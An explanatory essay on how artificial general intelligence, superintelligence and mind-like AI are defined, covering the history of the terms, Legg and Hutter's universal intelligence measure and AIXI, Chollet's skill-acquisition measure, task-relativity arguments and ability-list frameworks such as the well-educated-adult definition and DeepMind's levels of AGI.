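# Whether AGI is one property or many, and how it differs from superintelligence and mind-like AI

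## The three terms and what is in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of cognitive tasks. Most writers set the bar at human level. AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program is narrow AI however well it plays. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Mind-like AI, the loosest of the three terms, covers machines that resemble a mind in having goals, thinking as people do, understanding, or being conscious. A definition of AGI or superintelligence may include some of these features or none.

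These terms have long been used outside the research literature. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was about to. Musser pointed out that month, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Such arguments are rarely about what a system did. In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported seeing "sparks" of AGI in the language model GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides in the debate that followed largely agreed about the model's performance but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Further test results cannot settle such a disagreement unless people first agree on what the results would have to show.

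### Where the terms come from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the phrase "artificial general intelligence". In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and concluded that such a machine would design even better ones in an "intelligence explosion". His definition does not include an intermediate, human-level stage or set any condition on how the machine works inside.

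The term "strong AI" came from philosophy, where it concerned understanding rather than level of ability. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished weak AI, the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind, from strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other cognitive states. Searle's main example was the work of Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. Given a story in which a man receives a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could infer that the man did not eat it. These programs were narrow AI, yet supporters of strong AI, as Searle described them, held that the programs understood the stories. Searle argued that no program, however capable, is sufficient for understanding. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later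 used "strong AI" for machine intelligence with the full human range, which is a claim about ability, and the phrase has had both meanings since.

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war. Gubrud feared arms races between states with self-replicating factories and automated armies, and needed a name for software that could replace people in running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle. Gubrud's AGI would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. It did not have to copy the brain or be "conscious". Gubrud doubted there would be a distinct human-level stage, and expected real systems to be only roughly human-like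 and to bypass human equivalence.

AI researchers did not notice that paper. The phrase spread after it was coined again, independently, in about 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a less provocative title than their working one, "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls two objections to "strong AI": Searle had already given it a meaning, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed to insult the builders of systems like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general factor that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He also concedes that no real system will be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

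In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term AGI as an attempt to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines, after years in which colleagues had concentrated on single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI when the term was new, remembers it as a pejorative that made everyone else's research look frivolous, although much of that research later helped the whole field. Both memories may well be accurate, and they help explain why the term has stayed vague, because contrasting AGI with narrow AI doesn't specify how much breadth is enough.

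The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its current sense. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly every field, and counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. The definition left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it has experiences. It excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects and do worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition now in general use, given at the start of this section, comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its "virtually all domains" is a slightly lower bar than Good's "all".

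### What a definition can be about

A definition of advanced AI may concern what a system can do, how it does it, or what effect it has on the world. Legg and Goertzel's best-known definition, a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, is about capability. Searle's strong AI is about process. "Transformative AI" is about impact. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016 as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

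Capability, impact and internal process can vary independently. A system that could do all the office jobs in a country, but was legally barred from doing them, would meet a capability definition without having any impact. Karnofsky allowed for the opposite case, AI that transforms society while lacking many human abilities. Two systems may also give identical answers but arrive at them in quite different ways.

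Many definitions of AGI combine capability with other conditions. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Outperforming humans is a matter of capability, but a system produces economic value only when somebody uses it, and "highly autonomous" requires it to act without supervision, a condition that a very able question-answering system would fail. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a timeline of such definitions, reproduces an early formulation from Goertzel's circle that requires both the ability to solve varied and unfamiliar problems and "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control".

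Researchers disagree about whether the definition of AGI should include process at all. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue that it should not in *Position: Levels of AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind. They say that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects, and that there is no scientific consensus on how to detect consciousness in a machine. They criticize Gubrud's definition for relying on process because it compares such systems with the brain. This is a little unfair, since Gubrud wrote that the systems need not be modeled on the brain.

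*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) objects to performance definitions on two grounds. The first is that they give engineers no guidance about what to build. This objection seems weak, since a definition of flight doesn't need to explain how to make a wing. The second is harder to dismiss. A collection of test results establishes general intelligence only if each test measures the capacity people take it to measure, and the most common reason for doubting a test is the suspicion that the system recalled the answer from its training data instead of working it out. So even someone who wants a definition based purely on capability may need to know something about how a system produced its answers before trusting the evidence.

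### Concepts, operational definitions and tests

Much of the confusion about AGI comes from mixing up disputes about the concept, its operational definition and the tests for it. Fever shows how the three differ. The concept is a body temperature raised by illness. The operational definition is the result that would count as a fever, such as a reading of 38 °C or more. The test is the thermometer. The concept can be useful even though the threshold is partly a convention, and even if a particular thermometer is broken.

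Legg and Goertzel's formula states a concept, but nobody can test a system against it without first deciding which tasks and which people it refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that OpenAI's charter also leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Morris and colleagues are more specific. Their "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. They compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so its written English is compared only with that of people literate and fluent in English. This settles which people to use but not which tasks, and Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard benchmark. They also do not specify how many tasks separate a general system from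 a narrow one.

Tests have the opposite problem, because they are concrete but only loosely connected to the concept of AGI. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Passing is neither sufficient nor necessary for AGI. Modern language models pass some versions, and Morris and colleagues remark that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, explains that a system smarter than any human could still fail, because imitating a human may be harder than outperforming one.

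Later proposals involve more varied tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested five, including understanding a film, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of them may show that a system is not an AGI, but passing them all might not be enough to show that it is one. Cooking also requires a robot body, which most definitions of AGI do not. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. This gives a number, but someone must still choose the jobs and decide what is acceptable. Exams written for people can also mislead, as Mitchell points out, because a machine with a given score on the bar exam may be unable to do the other things that a person with that score could do.

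### One quantity, a bundle or a convenient label

Better tests would be welcome, but they would leave open what kind of thing the tests are after. Three familiar words show the possibilities.

Mass is one quantity. Any two objects either have the same mass or one has more, and accurate scales will rank them the same way. Physical fitness is a bundle of partly correlated abilities, such as strength, endurance and flexibility. These often go together, but a weightlifter may be strong and short of breath, and there is no fact about whether the weightlifter is fitter than a marathon runner until someone decides how much each ability counts. "Weed" is a useful word that people apply with confidence, but it groups dandelions with bindweed because gardeners want neither, and a plant that is a weed in one field may be the crop in the next.

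If AGI is like mass, there is a fact about which of two systems has more general intelligence, and "AGI" marks a point on a real scale, even if people choose that point by convention. If it is like fitness, each system has a profile of abilities, and how two systems rank overall depends on how one weights those abilities, unless one system does at least as well as the other on all of them. If it is like "weed", then "Is this AGI?" stands in for a more practical question, such as whether the system can replace an employee or whether a regulator should step in, and people with different purposes may properly give different answers about the same machine.

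Each view has support. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many psychologists have attributed this to a single underlying factor, the g that Goertzel's term recalls. Scientific American quotes two psychologists who resist this idea. Gary Lupyan holds that IQ tests capture the cultural values and conditions of their time. Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, and these can conflict. Her example is young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If Gopnik is right, general intelligence is not like mass, but it could still be like fitness, whose components also conflict, since the bulk that helps a weightlifter slows a runner. Her other remark, that AGI is little more than a good marketing slogan, is closer to the comparison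 with weeds.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* diagnoses the dispute using the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept. Such a concept expresses approval and has many parts, and rival parties apply it to their own advantage while knowing that others apply it differently.

Technical definitions divide in the same way. Some list abilities such as reasoning, memory and planning, while others define AGI by a single mechanism behind them. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects to the lists because they are never complete and because a set of narrow capabilities is not obviously general intelligence. But it also calls the single-mechanism definitions "aspirations", and its objection to lists is fully convincing only if generality is something beyond the listed abilities. Someone who thinks of AGI as a kind of fitness would deny that it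 is.

### Four senses of "mind-like", and the single scale

A machine may have agency, meaning that it has lasting goals and chooses actions to pursue them without a person supplying each step. It may reach its answers by processes like those of human cognition. It may understand what words and symbols mean, and not merely manipulate them by rule. Or it may be conscious, so that there is something it is like to be that machine.

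In everyday talk, people conflate these with one another and with capability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who now say "AGI" either mean superintelligence or are asking whether the system has a soul or is conscious. The confusion is understandable, because until recently the only general intelligence anyone had met was human, which comes with goals, understanding and consciousness, and nobody had much practical need to separate them.

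That habit leads to a common picture in which all AI systems fall on one scale. Narrow AI is at the bottom, AGI is at about human level, superintelligence is higher, and a mind appears somewhere along the way. This picture combines several claims that a person could accept or reject separately. One is that capability is a single dimension, so any two systems can be ranked. Another is that superintelligence is more of what AGI already has and comes later. A third is that goals, understanding and consciousness arrive once there is enough capability.

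Even the claim that AI systems can be ranked along a single dimension runs into awkward cases. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, whereas the first large language models could attempt almost anything, though they were barely articulate. Morris and colleagues therefore rate breadth and performance separately. In their 2023 classification, AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman and narrow, while the ChatGPT of that year is general and, on most tasks, roughly level with an unskilled person. Ranking the two on a single scale requires deciding how much depth in one task is worth compared with breadth across many.

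## General intelligence as a single quantity

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a way to weigh depth against breadth that does not depend on which tasks people care about. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI" a few years earlier, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically, which produced a formula that assigns one number to any agent, whether a person, a fly or a program. If the formula is right, general intelligence is a quantity like mass.

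### Legg and Hutter's measure

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, the agent is a player who guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. The guess is the action, and the reward is a dollar for a right answer. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, but if the coins were biased, an intelligent player would notice and change the guess. Since the environment determines what earns reward, the same setup covers winning at chess or solving a puzzle.

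Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (upsilon), as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.

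K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long record of coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. Program length depends on the computer that runs the program, so the definition needs a fixed "reference machine", an idealized general-purpose computer. Each environment has weight 2^(−K(μ)) in the total, so each additional bit of complexity halves its weight.

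Simple environments get more weight partly because the sum has to be finite, which rules out giving infinitely many environments the same positive weight. The deeper reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so they already count a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity so that agents with this preference score well on average. The weights depend on complexity rather than difficulty, and a very complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

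In easy cases the formula gives sensible rankings. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the rest. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations would score higher, since almost every environment has some regularity that such a program can exploit. Unlike IQ, which only places a person relative to other people, Υ does not depend on a population. This is an advantage when measuring machines, because some may outperform others by orders of magnitude and the population changes with every new model.

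### AIXI, and why nobody can compute the score

No program can find the shortest description of every environment. A programmer may find shorter and shorter descriptions, but in general can't prove that any of them is the shortest. K is therefore uncomputable, and so is Υ. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, which nobody can fully verify either. If they instead defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

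This seems a good defense of the concept, but an evaluator who wants a score still has to sample a finite number of environments and replace K with something computable. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and conceded that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

Hutter had already described the agent, AIXI, that reaches the formula's maximum. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the course of action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI is uncomputable too, so nobody can build it, but it serves as an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still places it at the end of a continuum of intelligence that passes through AGI and superintelligence.

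### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents. Agent A is excellent in one environment and poor in the others, while agent B is fair in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | K after swap | Weight after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.25 |
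| 3 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |

With the original weights, A scores 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.575 and B scores 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525, so A is the more intelligent agent. Swapping the complexities of environments 1 and 3 lowers A's score to 0.125 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.275 and leaves B's at 0.525. This reverses the ranking, although neither agent has changed. A leads by 0.4 in environment 1 and trails by 0.4 in each of the others, so A scores higher only when environment 1 weighs more than the other two together.

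Changing the reference machine can produce such a swap. On a computer with a built-in instruction for chess, the program for chess is very short. The effect is limited, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by using a translation program, and complexities can differ by no more than that program's length. Legg and Hutter therefore call K nearly independent of the machine. In the example, no complexity changes by more than two bits, which would be negligible in measuring a long string. But a two-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by four, which is enough to reverse the order.

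Legg and Hutter admitted that the relative intelligence of agents can change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the reference machine was itself simple. Jan Leike and Hutter examined the problem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) and described their results as "entirely negative". They start from any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They then imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation, an outcome they call "hell". A suitably chosen reference machine gives this environment a large weight. A version of AIXI that uses that machine will stick to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It will never learn that hell does not exist, because it could only find out by deviating.

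This version of AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with the original machine. Leike and Hutter can also keep AIXI unchanged and choose a measure that gives almost all the weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action and rewards any other. AIXI then scores almost 0 and other agents almost 1. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine gives a score very close to the maximum.

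Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is better than another across all computable environments, so changing the weights can alter which of two agents scores higher. If one agent does better than another in some environment, there is another environment that rewards what the second agent does at the point where their behavior diverges and punishes what the first does.

These proofs show that bad machines exist, but the machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves say that people should regard them as unnatural. The results show that no theorem guarantees the ranking of ordinary agents, but not that ordinary choices of machine would scramble it. Nobody has found a principled way of excluding the bad machines. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no solution. Another proposal allows only machines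 that a standard machine can imitate with a short translation program, and vice versa. Leike and Hutter object that somebody must then choose the standard machine. The restriction also may not exclude much. To make AIXI follow a policy for as long as it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, they need a machine that can imitate the standard one with a translation program of only ten bits.

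Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that an agent has the maximum score exactly when it acts optimally given the weights in the measure. The top score therefore depends on acting according to the measure's assumptions about which environments are likely. Legg and Hutter would answer that simplicity is the right assumption. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. On that view, agreeing on a reference machine would not be enough to justify them.

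Defenders of a single measure of intelligence can accept that it depends on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard. Others choose the machine deliberately. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the reference machine and ordinary phrases as its programs. For the sequence Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, a suitable program is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Its length in bits depends on how improbable the phrase is under the model after that sequence. Hernández-Orallo adds the logarithm of the number of steps the model takes to produce the answer, following a computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity that counts running time.

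Twelve language models took the resulting test. The calculated difficulty of the items correlated at −0.79 with the models' performance on them, and the models' overall scores correlated at 0.76 with a general capability index from the research group Epoch. This is a usable single scale, and it can grade items that no present system can solve. However, "simple" now means simple to a machine trained on human writing, whereas Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid tying intelligence to any culture or species. The test also consists of sequence puzzles, so it leaves out the part of the original measure that concerns acting in an environment.

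### Chollet's alternative: how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objects to counting success at all, because developers can make a program succeed at a task without making it able to do much else. He describes a program that stores a vast number of game situations with a good move for each, and meets a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, yet it would have almost no ability to cope with anything else. Skill is better evidence of intelligence in humans, because nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays well must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess is useful elsewhere. The chess computer Deep Blue played well because its engineers designed it to, so its skill is evidence of their intelligence.

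Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks. In his formal version, a system practices a task and produces a frozen "skill program", which evaluators test on new situations. For a given level of skill, the system scores higher the more those situations differ from the ones it practiced on, and lower the more practice or built-in knowledge it needed. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea more simply as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and structural head start that the learning required.

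Legg and Hutter had considered efficiency but left it out. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it the more intelligent of the two for having a smaller brain. This is persuasive about computing power, but Chollet's ratio concerns experience and prior knowledge. The two sides differ less on experience than they seem to, because a slow learner in Legg and Hutter's setup loses reward while it is learning, which lowers its score. They differ mainly on the knowledge an agent has before the test begins, since Chollet subtracts credit for it while Legg and Hutter count the resulting performance wherever the knowledge came from.

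Two systems could be tested on a hundred games. One has a table of good moves for all of them, compiled from millions of recorded matches, and averages 0.9 from the start. The other has never seen any of the games and averages 0.7 after ten practice rounds of each. The table wins if only success on these games counts, but the learner wins easily by Chollet's standard. Legg and Hutter's full sum also includes countless other environments, in which this table would be useless. A large enough table, however, can overcome this problem. Using a version of the measure that discounts distant rewards, Leike and Hutter prove that a finite table of AIXI's early moves can score as close to AIXI as one likes. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence and say they do not care whether a successful agent is a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Chollet would count nearly everything in that table as built-in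 knowledge and give it hardly any credit.

An employer with a fixed job to fill wants to know how well a system performs, while somebody worried about unforeseen situations wants to know how fast it adapts. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, treats performance and speed of adaptation as separate dimensions and notes that a system may be highly capable but slow to learn, or the reverse. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. This is a problem for the view that general intelligence is one quantity, because two plausible measures of it can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

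Chollet rejects the search for a universal quantity of intelligence. He argues that human intelligence is specialized, much as a fit human body is still unfit for most of the universe. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a page, but do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules at finding the longest. Chollet concludes that any measure needs a stated scope, and that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". Besides a scope, his formula requires a value for each task, a threshold for solving it and a fixed universal computer on which all the programs run. It yields a single number, but requires more choices than Legg and Hutter's measure.

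Chollet also introduced a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which relies only on knowledge he thinks people are born with, such as the idea of an object and small numbers. A high ARC score does not measure his ratio. Hernández-Orallo points out that the formula plays no part in the test, whose designers made most of the puzzles by hand and set their difficulty by how well people do.

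### Is generality only relative to a distribution of tasks?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that AGI depends on the chosen tasks and so is not an absolute property. Majumdar treats it as a relation between an agent and four other things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, practice and time.

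An agent qualifies as AGI if it satisfies nine axioms. Five concern generality. The agent must succeed on most tasks in the distribution, become competent at new tasks after limited practice, and use its experience with some tasks to do better on new ones. It must also handle combinations of tasks that it can do separately, and lose little performance under specified disturbances. The other four require it to pursue high-level goals, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success accurately, and obey constraints. The axioms on experience and tools both require measurable improvement, so, oddly, an agent that scored perfectly without either would not be AGI.

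Majumdar's central theorem is that an agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and fail to be AGI under another. The proof uses two distributions, one containing only a task that the agent does well and the other only a task that it does badly. Few people would describe success at a single repeated task as general, so the proof establishes very little about the broad distributions people have in mind when they speak of AGI.

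Majumdar's more ambitious theorem states that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can destroy AGI status, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 2%, moving 1% of the probability onto tasks that it fails raises its failure rate to about 3%, and it still qualifies. Only an agent already at the limit can lose AGI status through an arbitrarily small change. The theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap, since its last step holds only if the definition tolerates no failures.

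Majumdar also proves that an agent's lowest average score, over all possible distributions on a finite set of tasks, equals its score on its weakest task. This is correct, but it does not rule out competence that is independent of the distribution, because an agent that passed every task in the set would pass under every distribution. The theorem on transfer is about evidence, because it limits the expected gap between an agent's average on the tasks it trained on and its average on the whole distribution. It does not limit how far learning can carry over to new tasks.

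Finally, Majumdar argues from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, that no program could inspect the code of any agent and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. But the theorem applies to almost every property of what unrestricted programs do, including whether they ever print a given word, and people can still test software. Majumdar's agents also have limited budgets, so an evaluator could in principle run an agent on every task in a finite set.

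The argument supports only the claim that a statement about generality should specify the tasks and how much each counts, which is compatible with the single-quantity view. Majumdar's framework contains a single number, the agent's average performance under the distribution. Legg and Hutter's score is also such an average, with tasks weighted by their simplicity. The average is also more stable than the label "AGI". If performance runs from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the probability from some tasks to others can change the average by at most 0.01. The reversal in the example of agents A and B required moving three-sevenths of the total weight.

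An agent's average performance depends on the distribution of tasks used to measure it. This counts against the idea that general intelligence belongs to an agent alone, as mass belongs to an object. Speed is also relative, to a frame of reference, and is still real, but physicists have a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another. No such rule converts an agent's average under one distribution into its average under a very different one, which has to be calculated from its results on the separate tasks. Adding up those results assumes that success in different environments is comparable. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies this assumption in Legg and Hutter's weights.

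The choice of weights matters less when the same system does better on most tasks. No agent is better in every computable environment, but one could easily be better on every task in a finite list that people care about. If B had scored 0.1 in each of the three environments, A would have ranked higher on every reference machine.

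## General intelligence as a list of abilities

A definition can list the abilities that a general intelligence needs and set a test for each, which gives a system a profile with one score per ability. People can run these tests, unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, which averages over every computable environment. But someone has to choose the abilities, set a pass mark for each and decide how to combine the scores.

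### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning the breadth and depth of that adult's abilities. The comparison is with one person, not with the pooled knowledge of all experts. The definition excludes manual skill and the specialist know-how that employers pay for.

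Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists. Over about a century, researchers gave many people a variety of mental tests and looked for sets of tests on which the same people did well. Each set is evidence of an ability. The theory arranges the abilities in three layers, with more than 80 narrow ones (such as scanning a picture for a detail) at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and the general factor g at the top. Almost all the major IQ tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow this structure. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started with a standard table of 16 broad abilities, which includes smell and touch, dropped six physical or sensory ones, and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten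 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
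| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name a color as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
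| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. It stops learning when training ends, so it keeps what a user tells it only while that remains in the context window, the text the model can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call using very long context windows in place of memory a "capability contortion". It takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. They also apply the term to search tools that make up for a model's unreliable recall of facts.

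Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, go through the missing points domain by domain. They expect ordinary engineering to supply nearly all of them, but think memory storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja, who helped write the definition, put the chance of a public model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. According to a later note on the article, newer models had made Khoja more confident in this forecast.

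It is harder to say how far those newer models have come on this scale, because in August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The figure of 57% describes a system from August 2025, so it does not show how far today's models still have to go.

The standard is also stricter than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not someone with a college degree. Calculus is worth two points and keeping a musical beat is worth one. A lawyer who has forgotten calculus and never learned to keep a beat would therefore fall short of AGI, which is an odd result for a definition that takes humans as its only existing example of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the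 definition also doesn't say whether a system must use an ability unprompted or only show it when a tester asks.

### Grading depth and breadth

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues classify AI systems in a grid by performance and breadth. Level 0, no AI, and "Emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, are below the "Competent" level. "Expert" and "Virtuoso", at the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and "Superhuman", where a system outperforms everyone, are above it. Breadth is either narrow or general, and general covers only non-physical tasks. They classify AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as a narrow Virtuoso.

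The grid has six rows for depth and two columns for breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead propose five levels of generality, based on how wide a range of tasks an agent has mastered. According to Lassiter and Bent (2026) in *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues make generality all or nothing. A system that could do all the clinical work of a hospital and nothing else would have to go in the narrow column with AlphaGo. For such cases, *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column, "broad", for systems that handle complex tasks in several domains.

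Finer grades are an improvement, but they make it more important to know how to count tasks. Translating from French and translating from Spanish could count as one task or two, and a system's level may depend on which.

Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Morris co-wrote, returns to a list of abilities. It names eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that draw on several of these at once, problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. They propose giving AI systems and a representative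 sample of adults who have finished secondary school the same tasks under the same conditions. For each of the ten faculties, they would report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms, without adding up the percentages.

Burnell and colleagues have so far only proposed this approach. The profiles they show are of hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build the evaluations.

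One of the hypothetical systems scores above the human median in all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say that it can match at least half of the sample, but this is true only for each faculty taken separately. Few people are above the median in all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. Human abilities are somewhat correlated, which raises the share, but if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of abilities correlated at 0.5, it would still be only about one in eleven.

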